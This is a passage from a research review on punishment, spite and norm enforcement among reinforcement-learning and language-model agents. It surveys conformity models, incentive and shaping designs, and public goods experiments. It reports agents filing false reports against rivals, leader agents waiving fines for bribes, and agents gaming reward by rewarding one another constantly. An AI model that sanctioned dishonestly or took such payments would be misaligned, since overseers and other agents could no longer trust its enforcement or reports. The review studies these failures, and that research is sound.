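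Henrich and Boyd doubted that people really punish through such an endless series of levels, and showed that a little conformity can replace it. People in their model mostly copy successful members but give some weight to copying the majority. Without punishment, conformity can sustain cooperation only if that weight exceeds one half. Where cooperation and punishment are already common, conformity can sustain the punishing with a weight of only about

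$$\frac{\varepsilon k}{D},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which people fail to act as they intend, $k$ the cost of punishing and $D$ the damage. At the token game's price, with mistakes 5% of the time, the weight needed is about 1.7%. It is so small because punishers seldom have to pay when almost everyone complies, so they do nearly as well as those who never punish.

The Classifier Norm Model also applies conformity to punishment. Its agents plant and clean for their own reward, but the bonus leads them to punish the same agents the group punishes. The experiment by Philippsen and colleagues showed that people conform less than these agents do when punishing strangers.

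If punishment can sustain any rule, something else must explain why groups often punish in ways that benefit them. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives the usual answer from theories of cultural evolution, that groups with beneficial rules do better in competition with other groups. Each run in the 2021 study contained only one group, so this competition could not occur.

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, built in a selection process. Individuals in their model repeatedly choose a role, such as farmer or hunter, and learn which pays best. Groups of selfish learners leave some necessary roles unfilled because those roles pay badly. After each choice, everyone rewards or punishes others according to a shared table, which states how much a person in one role should give to or take from a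 person in another. The table starts with random entries. A program alters it and keeps the change if it raises

$$R-\lambda\,\lVert S\rVert_0,$$

where $R$ is the group's average payoff, $\lVert S\rVert_0$ the number of rules in the table $S$ and $\lambda$ the charge for each rule.

Under the resulting tables, individuals transferred payoff to others for taking the roles that the group needed. Groups that used the tables earned more than groups of selfish or altruistic learners. But Yaman and colleagues note that sanctions in their model can shape learning in any direction. The tables were useful because the program selected them for average payoff. Individuals also had to apply the table, so the model cannot explain why anyone would choose to punish.

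### Can conduct reveal a bad rule?

A group might settle on planting blue and fire at any agent that plants red. If a researcher forced an agent to plant red, the others would fire at it, but they would not fire at a blue planter that the researcher moved to another part of the field. This is enforcement as long as the shots take more reward from a red planter than it gains by planting red.

Tests of motive would not classify these agents as spiteful either. The bonus rewards firing, not the target's loss, so it gives an agent no reason to hit a blue planter, whether richer or poorer. The agent would keep firing at red planters in a final round, or with a beam that did no damage, as would the agents rewarded for punishing in the berry game with marked offenders. Someone who counted every planter as a contributor would call the same shots antisocial punishment, since a red planter may work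 as hard as a blue one. Both descriptions are correct, as they were for the group that fined its most generous members.

If the rule in force is defined as whatever the group punishes, the group's punishments will almost inevitably fit it, so the test risks being circular. A researcher should therefore infer the rule from one stretch of play and measure $p$ and $q$ in a later one. The 2021 study comes close to this, because its classifiers still predicted shots fairly well long after their training had stopped.

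Calling the blue rule harmful requires comparing what agents earn under it with what they would earn under another rule. The growth rates in the berry game allow a rough comparison. The table sets each agent's reward in an all-blue field to 1, assumes equal shares of the harvest and ignores the time and losses of planting and punishing.

| What grows | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
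|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds of each colour | 0.56 at most | 0.56 at most |
| All blue | 1 | 1 |
| All red | 2 | 1 |
| All green | 1 | 2 |

The blue rule benefits everyone compared with an evenly mixed field, which is roughly what a group without a rule might have. But under a red rule, half the group would earn twice as much as under blue, and nobody would earn less. Blue therefore fails both a standard based on total reward and one that rejects any rule when another would help some members and hurt none.

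*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes work that steers emerging norms by the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, under which the best arrangement is the one where the worst-off do best. In this game, the worst-off earn 1 under all three single-colour rules, so maximin gives no reason to prefer red or green to blue. None of these standards gives a reason to choose between red and green, since each colour benefits a different half of the group.

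Facts about the environment matter as much as the standard. Yaman and colleagues give the example of a norm that encourages farmers to become soldiers, which may save a community under threat but impoverish one at peace. The sanctions could be identical in both communities, so testing only the enforcers would not distinguish the two cases.

Each of these judgements requires knowing what agents earn, or would earn under another rule. Vinitsky and colleagues deliberately left that information out of their design, since companies may want to keep their agents' rewards private and people cannot publish theirs. Agents that share only their punishments can agree on a rule, but they cannot learn from the record of punishments that another rule would serve them better.

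### Newcomers and false accusations

The 2021 agents learned their rules over hundreds of millions of steps. Recent studies instead put a language model into a group that already has a rule and test whether the model can work it out quickly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by or how to queue. The model spends 200 steps among scripted agents, and a red X marks anyone who breaks the rule. The model then has to complete tasks in new situations without once breaking the rule itself.

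The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in learning the rule. The models' stated beliefs improved most after their own breaches, less after others' breaches, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a mistaken rule while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without penalty, and dropped it only after being penalized itself. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success rate on unfamiliar rules from 0 to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from others. Access to every punishment in the group, which helped the agents in the 2021 study, is therefore of limited use to these models. The newcomers could not punish anyone, but an enforcer that had learned the wrong rule would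 punish agents that had followed the real one.

A newcomer can also mistake a harmless habit for the rule. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), the other agents refused to share their reasoning with a newcomer unless its messages included something arbitrary, such as a made-up word. The newcomers copied individual quirks that nobody enforced, even when copying used up a strict word limit. In *NormGym*, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the other agents' unpunished habits for the rule, though the researchers tested this only on eight rules it had already mastered. The type of signal may explain part of the difference. In *NormGym*, a red X follows one particular move, whereas a refusal to reply doesn't show which part of the message was at fault.

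An agent may read a sanction correctly and still not change its behavior. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one language-model agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept offending. The agent had been instructed in its profile to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a penalty. The agents in the 2021 study changed because training adjusted their policies after each loss. A language model that does not learn from its losses responds to a sanction only if its instructions and earlier training lead it to.

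Agents can also sanction others dishonestly. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language models report one another for breaking written rules, and removed any agent that another reported. They had fine-tuned half of the agents on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. In simulations of social media marketing and of competing chatbot services, these agents filed many false reports against rivals, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In a fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch and so gave them a selfish reason to report real violations.

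Ye and Steinhardt got better results by keeping a reliability score for each agent and lowering it more steeply for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism removed good agents half as often while removing bad ones at the same rate. But a report can be judged false only if the rule exists independently of the reports, as it did here because the researchers had written the rules down. Agents that learn the rule from punishments alone have nothing to check reports against. With a classifier like the one in the 2021 study, dishonest agents would only have to raise the group's rate of fire at one kind of target above average, and honest agents would then start to earn a bonus for joining in.

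## Rewarding the effect of enforcement instead of the harm

An agent rewarded for joining in a punishment, or for each hit, gets the same reward whether or not the punishment changes anyone's behaviour. Designers have several ways to avoid rewarding an agent for another's loss. They can be compared by asking whether an agent could ever gain by hitting a cooperator, whether it gains when others offend, and whether any agent would still punish when doing so lowers its own reward.

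### Learning from what an incentive changes

Giving rewards to others is as hard to learn as fining them in Cleanup, because in both cases the agent loses reward immediately and benefits only later. A recipient usually takes several episodes to change its behavior, but an ordinary learner credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by giving each agent a separate incentive function, which decides how much to reward others for their actions, and by training the agents in a loop.

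1. The agents play an episode and hand out rewards.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, counting those rewards along with the environment's.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it gave away in the first.

Leaving out the charge, giver $i$ changes the parameters $\eta_i$ of its incentive function in the direction

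$$\nabla_{\eta_i}J_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla_{\eta_i}\hat\theta_j\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta_j}J_i,$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ is agent $j$'s policy after its update and $J_i$ is the giver's environment reward in the second episode. The first factor measures how the incentive changed $j$'s policy, and the second how much that change was worth to $i$. An incentive that changes nothing earns nothing.

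Yang and colleagues worked this out for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Defecting always gains a player 1. If the giver pays $\eta_C$ for cooperation and $\eta_D$ for defection, the recipient's chance of cooperating moves in proportion to

$$\eta_C-\eta_D-1.$$

A partner's cooperation is always worth 2 to the giver, so the giver's updates raise $\eta_C$ and lower $\eta_D$ until the partner earns more by cooperating than by defecting. Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation, and in simulations the agents came close to it. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

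These incentives could not fall below zero, so the agents could reward but never fine. Without that limit, the same updates would push $\eta_D$ below zero in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents would fine defectors. But the method favours any change that benefits the agent giving the incentive, whether or not it serves a rule. In Cleanup, an agent has fewer apples when a cleaner comes over to eat, so it could learn to fine cleaners for eating. It would then benefit from punishing cooperators, because the fines would keep them cleaning.

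An agent can exploit others even by rewarding them. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, their agent defected and rewarded the other for cooperating. The pair's total was about −3, compared with −2 under mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such exploitation. Chelărescu (2021) studies this problem in a master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

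The incentive function also became less accurate after it had succeeded. Yang and colleagues tested the apple collector with scripted partners. For a time, the collector gave much more reward to a partner that cleaned the river than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. Late in training it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed.

### Who pays when everyone benefits

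An agent trained this way gains nothing from an offence, but it will give incentives only if it recovers the reward it loses by giving them. Yang and colleagues set this deduction at zero in the prisoner's dilemma and at one ten-thousandth of the amount given in Cleanup. A large deduction drove incentives to zero before the agents could learn their effects. In a third game, one agent could leave through a door and earn 10 if others pulled a lever. The agents that left still rewarded the others for pulling it, even though the full amount was deducted. But the agent that left kept the whole 10, so it could not rely on another beneficiary to give the incentives.

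Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied larger groups, in which agents could both reward and fine others at a cost. Each agent learned its incentives from its own environment reward minus what they cost. Cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly. In a simplified version of the problem, they calculated how much better learning favours contributing and punishing over contributing alone, and got

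$$-k\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j^{D},$$

where $k$ is the cost of punishing a defector and $\theta_j^{D}$ is the probability that agent $j$ defects. This is negative whenever anyone might defect, so learning always moves agents away from punishing. It is the second-order free-rider problem in one line.

The remedy is an extra training term that pushes agents who behave alike to treat others alike. An agent that eats apples then learns to give the same rewards and fines as the other apple eaters, so it can't leave the rewarding and fining to them. With this term, groups of up to ten agents cooperated stably in Cleanup. Partway through one run, agents near the apples rewarded those that cleaned and fined those that stood beside the waste without cleaning it, but by the end they gave only rewards.

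The extra term makes agents agree on whom to punish, regardless of who that is. If most apple eaters fined cleaners, the term would push the rest to do the same, much like the bonus in the Classifier Norm Model. Dong and colleagues reported the average incentive that cleaners received, which combines rewards and fines and so could hide some fines.

### Fines that the punisher keeps

Another way to get agents to punish is to let them keep the fine. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien paired agents at random and let each name one action, cooperation or defection, that it would penalise. If the partner took that action, the fine moved from the partner to the agent that penalised it, so the punisher profited directly from the partner's loss. The agents are ordinary Q-learners and, unlike those in the similarly titled 2020 paper, take no account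 of how others learn.

In groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents, cooperation rose above 90%. In the 64-agent game, the fine was 160, while contributing reduced an agent's payoff by only 0.97 after its own share of the return. On average, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection, 10 cooperated and penalised cooperation, and 4 defected and penalised cooperation. The agents that penalised cooperation did not disappear with further training.

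These counts allow a rough calculation of $p$ and $q$, the chances that a defector and a cooperator suffer a fine.

| | Chance of a fine | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| A defector | 79% | 127 |
| A cooperator that penalises defection | 22% | 36 |

The difference of about 91 far exceeds the 0.97 gained by defecting, so the fines enforce cooperation despite the many errors. But each agent gains only 1 point a round from full cooperation, and a cooperator loses about 36 times that much to misdirected fines. The group's total doesn't show this loss, because another agent gains whatever the cooperator loses.

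With 60 cooperators and 4 defectors, an agent here earns a reward of about 150 a round for penalising cooperation and about 10 for penalising defection. Why most agents kept penalising defection is unclear. Perhaps they learned its value early, when defectors were common, and updated it too slowly afterwards. If so, cooperation lasted because the agents had not discovered their most rewarding option. Faster learners might penalise cooperators until contributing was no longer worthwhile.

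The design solves the second-order problem. In a 16-agent version, Schmid and colleagues found that late in training, agents that could impose fines earned more than those that could not, regardless of how many of each there were. But agents that punish defectors earn only when someone defects, so they benefit from other agents' offences, just as agents rewarded for each hit do.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

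A badly chosen shaping reward can lead an agent to repeat useless behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. Similarly, an agent that receives a bonus for each punishment could let its target recover and then punish it again.

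Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer assigns every state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 5 while an idler is suffering from a fine and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Fining the idler brings $0.9\times5-0=4.5$. When the idler recovers a step later, the agent receives $0.9\times0-5=-5$, which discounting reduces to −4.5. The cycle earns nothing:

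$$4.5-4.5=0.$$

An ordinary bonus of 5 for each fine would have earned 5 every time. The cancellation works for any sequence of states, because each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over $T$ steps the extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer also sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, the total depends only on where the agent started. Otherwise, an agent could gain reward by leaving its target harmed at the end.

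For a single agent, this means the best policy stays the same. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko) extends the result to groups, where the shaping reward leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

Because potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, it gives an agent no new reason to harm cooperators or welcome offences, but also no new reason to enforce a rule. Suppose punishing a free rider costs an agent 5 tokens and brings back only 3. The shaping rewards sum to the same amount whether or not the agent punishes, so punishing still loses it 2 tokens.

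Shaping might still help agents learn enforcement that is already in their interest. A group that stays together can have one equilibrium in which nobody punishes and everybody defects, and another in which the threat of punishment sustains cooperation. Shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. For example, a designer could make the potential 5 for each agent currently cleaning the river. An agent whose fine gets an idler to clean would then receive an early reward, before more apples grow, while an agent that drives a cleaner away would receive an early penalty. Tempting a cleaner to stop and then fining it back to work would bring no net gain.

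*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any shaping reward of another form can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The penalty for earning less than others and the payment per hit both take other forms, which is why they could produce agents that punish at a loss. A designer who wants such agents has to give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

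### Penalties from outside the group

If the environment imposes the penalties, no agent gives up reward to impose them or gains reward from them. *LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed 40,000 agents on a grid, where each played a public goods game in five overlapping groups of neighbours. Contributing to all five groups took 5 from an agent's payoff and added back $r$. A defecting agent lost $0.5n$, where $n$ was the number of its four neighbours that cooperated.

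An agent therefore does better by cooperating when

$$0.5\,n>5-r.$$

An agent needs three cooperating neighbours at $r=4.0$ but only two at $r=4.3$. In 50 trials, average cooperation was close to zero at $r=4.0$ and almost complete at $r=4.3$. Without the penalty, cooperation appeared only at around $r=5$.

Larger penalties lowered the threshold further but gave erratic results. When defectors lost 1.1 for each cooperating neighbour, everyone cooperated at $r=3.0$ and nobody did at 3.1. Yang, Yang and colleagues suggest that excessive punishment distorts the payoffs. But at both values an agent needs two cooperating neighbours for cooperation to be the better choice, and the loss from cooperating is slightly smaller at 3.1, so chance in training seems a likelier explanation.

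The fine grows with the number of cooperators nearby, so it is strongest where defectors border cooperators. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) found that a similar pattern had an advantage when agents had to pay to punish. Some of their punishers doubled both the fine and its cost in groups where at least half the members cooperated. This eliminated defectors at fines about 15% lower than were needed when punishers doubled them in groups where fewer than half cooperated. In both studies, by design, only defectors could be fined, so neither shows what would happen if whoever imposed the fines sometimes mistook a cooperator for a defector.

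A central authority can also learn which penalties to set. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planner that could reward or fine two learning agents. Like the incentive functions described above, the planner accounted for how its payments would change the agents' policies, but it aimed to raise the sum of both agents' game payoffs. That sum falls when an agent commits an offence, and also when a fine makes a cooperator less willing to cooperate.

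In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner raised the probability of mutual cooperation from 0.004% to 98.7%. The incentives it gave shrank as defection became rare. But when the researchers switched it off and let the agents continue learning, that probability fell to 0.48%. In Stag Hunt, a game where neither player gains by defecting on a cooperator, cooperation survived without the planner. Outside enforcement removes the second-order problem for the agents, but somebody has to keep it running wherever agents would otherwise gain by defecting.

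The planner also needs good information. When it had to estimate the value of the agents' policies from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma reached only 61.3%, and the planner handed out about four times as much per round.

Language-model agents seem to favour central penalties when they write the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group in 30 runs across three environments. They never proposed that members pay to punish one another, but about half the runs produced penalties that the simulation or an overseer would apply.

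### Paying for compliance

Rewarding cooperators avoids direct harm, but it can be expensive. If a share $x$ of agents cooperate, rewarding each cooperator with $w$ costs $wx$ per agent, while spending $w$ to fine each defector costs $w(1-x)$. Rewards are cheaper only while fewer than half cooperate. Baumann and colleagues' planner learned to follow this pattern, rewarding cooperation at first and switching to punishing defection once most actions were cooperative.

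In the token game, a player gains 12 tokens by free riding, so a reward for contributing must exceed 12 tokens to make contributing worthwhile. Rewarding all four players therefore costs more each round than the 48 tokens the group gains from full cooperation. If the members fund the rewards themselves, the payments cancel out. An outsider would have to pay for the rewards every round, whereas a credible fine costs nothing while everyone complies.

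Members who provide rewards also face the second-order free-rider problem. In Dong and colleagues' runs, one agent learned to reward cleaning while others benefited from the apples without contributing to the reward. Replacing fines with rewards therefore doesn't settle who will provide the incentive.

Rewards have their own problems. When Dong and colleagues trained agents to give rewards, they tried counting the rewards each agent received from others. The agents learned to reward one another constantly, regardless of behavior, and these rewards far outweighed those from the game. When Schmid and colleagues replaced their fines with rewards, learning became less stable. Some reward sizes increased cooperation, while others produced little or none.

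An agent rewarded for cleaning also benefits from having something to clean. If it could pollute the river, it might alternate between polluting and cleaning to keep earning the reward. Withholding a reward can also do harm, because an agent that has come to depend on payment for cleaning loses if the payer stops, even though nobody has fined it.

### Training against spite

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 proposals, Macé and colleagues start from the agent's preferences instead of its punishments. They suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others, to offset whatever in training favours spite. This reward can be written as $w$ times each other agent's payoff, added to the agent's own.

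In the Cleanup example, the shot lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and a cleaner's by 50, and it frees five apples. A selfish agent gains 4. With the extra term it gains $4-50w$, so the shot is a loss for any weight $w$ above 0.08. Offences also lower the agent's reward, since they reduce what others earn.

The same term can make an agent punish for the benefit of strangers. In the token game, five points cost the punisher 5 tokens and the free rider 15. If the free rider then contributes for ten rounds in a new group of full contributors, that group earns 12 tokens more in each round. The punisher gains overall if

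$$120w>5+15w,$$

which requires a weight of only about 0.05. A prosocial term thus rewards the effect of enforcement directly, and a fairly small one can overcome the second-order problem. But the agent still has to learn that its fine caused the later contributions, which is the difficulty that Yang and colleagues' look-ahead update was designed to solve.

Macé and colleagues also propose that developers select agents by score instead of rank. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. It now leads 9 to 7, so selection by rank favours it even though its score fell. In training, the researchers would replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games in which an agent gains from appearing willing to accept a clash that would harm it.

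Agents that learn by imitation could pick up vengefulness from people who retaliate at a loss to themselves. Developers could filter out such demonstrations or instruct the people who provide them. Filtering by target would remove examples of people fining cooperators, but it would not separate deterrence from revenge against defectors, because the two can look identical in a single demonstration. Removing all punishment of defectors might leave an agent that never enforces anything.

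Macé and colleagues suggest searching for inputs that provoke spite and penalising the response, but this faces the same difficulty. They want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so they say developers first need good tests for spite. They raise the possibility of examining the agent's reasoning behind a punishment. The 2023 post contains proposals but no experiments.

### Which designs have faced the test

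The studies differ in whether agents could harm cooperators at all, and in whether the researchers would have noticed.

| Design | Could it harm a cooperator? | Evidence on misdirected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards (Yang and colleagues) | Not by fining | Tested only for misdirected rewards |
| Learned rewards and fines (Dong and colleagues) | Yes | Average incentive to cleaners, not fines on them |
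| Fines the punisher keeps (Schmid and colleagues) | Yes | Counted, and persistent |
| Potential-based shaping (Ng and colleagues) | Only where it already paid | Follows from a proof, not an experiment |
| Environmental penalty (Yang, Yang and colleagues) | No | Excluded by design, so not tested |
| Learning planner (Baumann and colleagues) | Yes | Payments recorded for each outcome of two-player games |
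| Training against spite (Macé and colleagues) | Depends on what the agent learns | None in the proposal |

The design with the clearest evidence is also the one that rewards agents for others' losses. In the other designs, low rates of misdirected harm are mostly predicted from theory or result from what the researchers allowed agents to do.

### Would less spiteful agents get worse deals?

If a willingness to harm others deters them, an agent without it may be easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues raise this as a risk of their proposals, since rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they believe is less spiteful.

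In the earlier example, a fight would destroy 10 units for each side. If a rival demands a payment of $x$ units in return for not fighting, an agent with weight $w$ on the rival's payoff values the fight at $-10-10w$ and paying at $-x+wx$.

| Weight on the rival's payoff | Value of fighting | Most it would pay to avoid a fight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (spiteful) | −5 | 3.3 |
| 0 (own payoff only) | −10 | 10 |
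| 0.5 (prosocial) | −15 | 30 |

A rival that knew these weights could demand three times as much from the selfish agent as from the spiteful one. The prosocial agent would hand over three times what it would lose in the fight, because it also gives positive weight to the rival's gain and to sparing the rival the fight. Adding concern for others therefore exposes an agent to extortion more than just removing spite does.

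Macé and colleagues reply that rivals would probably not adjust their demands much, because they may not know what shaped the agent's preferences or may have already committed to a bargaining strategy. Spite that rivals cannot detect gives an agent no bargaining power but still makes it more willing to fight, so removing the spite would be a clear gain. This argument is weaker where developers publish their training methods or rivals can inspect an agent.

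Macé and colleagues add that their proposals matter most if alignment fails and an AI does not pursue its developers' aims. A worse deal for such an AI is not a loss to the people the objection was meant to protect. But developers also have the least control over what the AI values in those cases. They acknowledge that it is very unclear how training choices would shape a misaligned AI's goals, and they judge reducing spite to be only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

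## Language-model agents that can punish

The learning agents described so far punished, or failed to, because of rewards a designer had chosen. A language model starts a game already trained on a vast amount of human writing, and it may fine other players at its first opportunity. Researchers have given dozens of models the option to fine others. Most report how much the models contributed or how often they punished, but few report which players the models punished.

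### Small models in the sixteen-city game

Teo ran the game from the sixteen-city experiment with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All four players in a game were copies of the same model. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The option to punish lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

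| Parameters (billions) | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Punishment slope, all rounds | Punishment slope, round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The slope is the number of extra punishment points a member receives for each extra token contributed. Three of the six models punished generous members more than stingy ones. Contributing a token normally leaves a player 0.6 tokens worse off, and each point removes 3, so a slope of $b$ makes contributing worthwhile only if

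$$-3b>0.6,$$

or $b$ is below −0.2. Among copies of the 1.5-billion model, an extra token cost its contributor about 2.5 tokens instead of 0.6. The largest model's slope of −0.25 was just steep enough to make contributing pay, yet its contributions did not rise. One possible reason is that the contribution prompts printed in the paper do not mention fines, so a model may have had only its lower earnings to go by.

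Retaliation does not seem to explain the pattern. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size. Teo adds that the models already targeted contributors in round one, before any had been fined, which is true of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models but not the 7-billion one. That model punished low contributors in round one and high contributors only later, so something during play must have changed its targets. Retaliation could still be the cause, since it can occur even when this correlation is zero.

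The fall in contributions is also uncertain because it varies with what the prompt calls the punishment. Teo repeated the game with four names for the same sanction. When the prompt called the points "fees", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens in the last round, slightly more than it did without punishment. The 14-billion-parameter model's contributions ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens depending on the name, a wider range than the 2.18-token drop from adding punishment. The slopes also changed substantially with the wording, and Teo presents them as a secondary finding that needs replication.

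The evidence is also limited because all six models come from one family and the program recorded zero punishment whenever it could not find a number in a model's reply. If those failures were unrelated to the target's contribution, they would pull the slopes towards zero without changing their sign.

Failing to benefit from punishment does not by itself make language-model agents different from people, since the option to punish did not raise contributions among participants in Athens or Muscat either.

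### Newer models contribute more when they can punish

More recent models gave the opposite result. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents reproduce 30 classic findings about people, including the effect of punishment in a public goods game. The study used eight models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, in groups of four agents over five rounds. Punishment raised last-round contributions by about 35% of the endowment on average. Contributions were higher with punishment in 36 of the 40 comparisons and lower in none.

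In one comparison, contributions without punishment fell from 46% of the endowment to nothing in five rounds. With punishment, they began at 49%, rose to 56% and stayed there, although the agents imposed no more fines after the first ones. This may differ from Teo's result partly because the Qwen 2.5 models' contributions mostly held steady or rose over ten rounds without punishment, leaving no decline for punishment to prevent.

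Zheng and colleagues do not report who received the fines. Contributions would probably have fallen if agents had mostly fined contributors, so the rise is indirect evidence of better targeting. The evidence is weak, though, because an agent might respond to any fine by contributing more.

### Rewards, messages and missing targets

In an earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 15-round games with seven copies of a model. In each round, every agent chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members received 20 extra tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient.

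People in the original version of this experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the language models rewarded more than they punished.

| Model | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Contributions of 15 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0% | 83% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.71 | 0% | 11% |
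| o1-mini | 0.60 | 69% | 24% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues defined a free rider as an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. GPT-4o mini and o3-mini at medium effort had no free riders, so they punished only agents that contributed more than 5 tokens. Those agents may still have been the lowest contributors in their group, so the punishments could have enforced a stricter standard. With o1-mini, most agents were free riders, but only 28% of its choices were for the group with sanctions, so many free riders could not be punished. We can therefore learn little about whom agents targeted from the ratio of punishments to rewards.

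Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, generally contributed less than the others. These experiments date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

Letting agents talk can increase punishment as well as cooperation. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four different models in a ten-round public goods game with punishment and let them exchange one-word messages. The messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the endowment but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Higher contributions raise a group's earnings in this game, so the loss must have come from punishment. When the return on contributions was 4 times the amount given instead of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480.0.

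Madmoun and Lahlou say that in the first version, agents that had signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Fining such an agent is enforcement if it broke its promise to cooperate, but misdirected if it cooperated as promised. Average payoffs cannot show which happened more often. In a related run without messages, a DeepSeek model fined a member for giving 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15, and described the fine as a worthwhile investment. The fine targeted the lowest contributor, but the offence was so small that the fine probably destroyed more than it could recover.

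### A leader with the power to fine

Groups can also give one member the job of punishing. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In each game, five agents played 15 rounds, with 10 points each per round, and one of them, the leader, could fine the others throughout. Fining cost the leader nothing, so it was not costly punishment, and the second-order free-rider problem was removed.

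All agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders were also told to maximise the group's earnings, and others to put the group first if the two conflicted. In the basic game, groups with a Haiku leader told only to maximise its own earnings earned 83 points a round. Groups with a Haiku leader told to put the group first earned 66, and their members contributed about a third as much. A fine lowers the group's earnings immediately, but the contributions it encourages come later, so a leader trying to protect those earnings may fine too little to deter anyone.

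In other games, members could offer the leader payments. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders imposed much smaller fines on free riders who had offered to pay, even when instructed to put the group first. Members who escaped a fine this way usually kept free riding. These leaders' fines depended on offers as well as contributions, which weakened enforcement but was not spiteful. Haiku members rarely offered payments. Haiku leaders with only the selfish instruction still imposed higher fines when payments were possible, including on members who offered nothing, and their groups earned less.

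One condition resembles the test with a target that cannot reform. The researchers replaced a member with a script that never contributed and offered the leader one point every round. When members could not see one another's fines, Haiku leaders' average fines rose by 64% under one of the three instructions and by 45% under another. Fining the script could neither change its behaviour nor warn the others, so a leader interested only in deterrence should have fined it less after seeing that fines had no effect. But the averages do not show how much of the increase came from fines on the script, and the leader could not have known at the start that the script would never change.

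### Punishing on behalf of others

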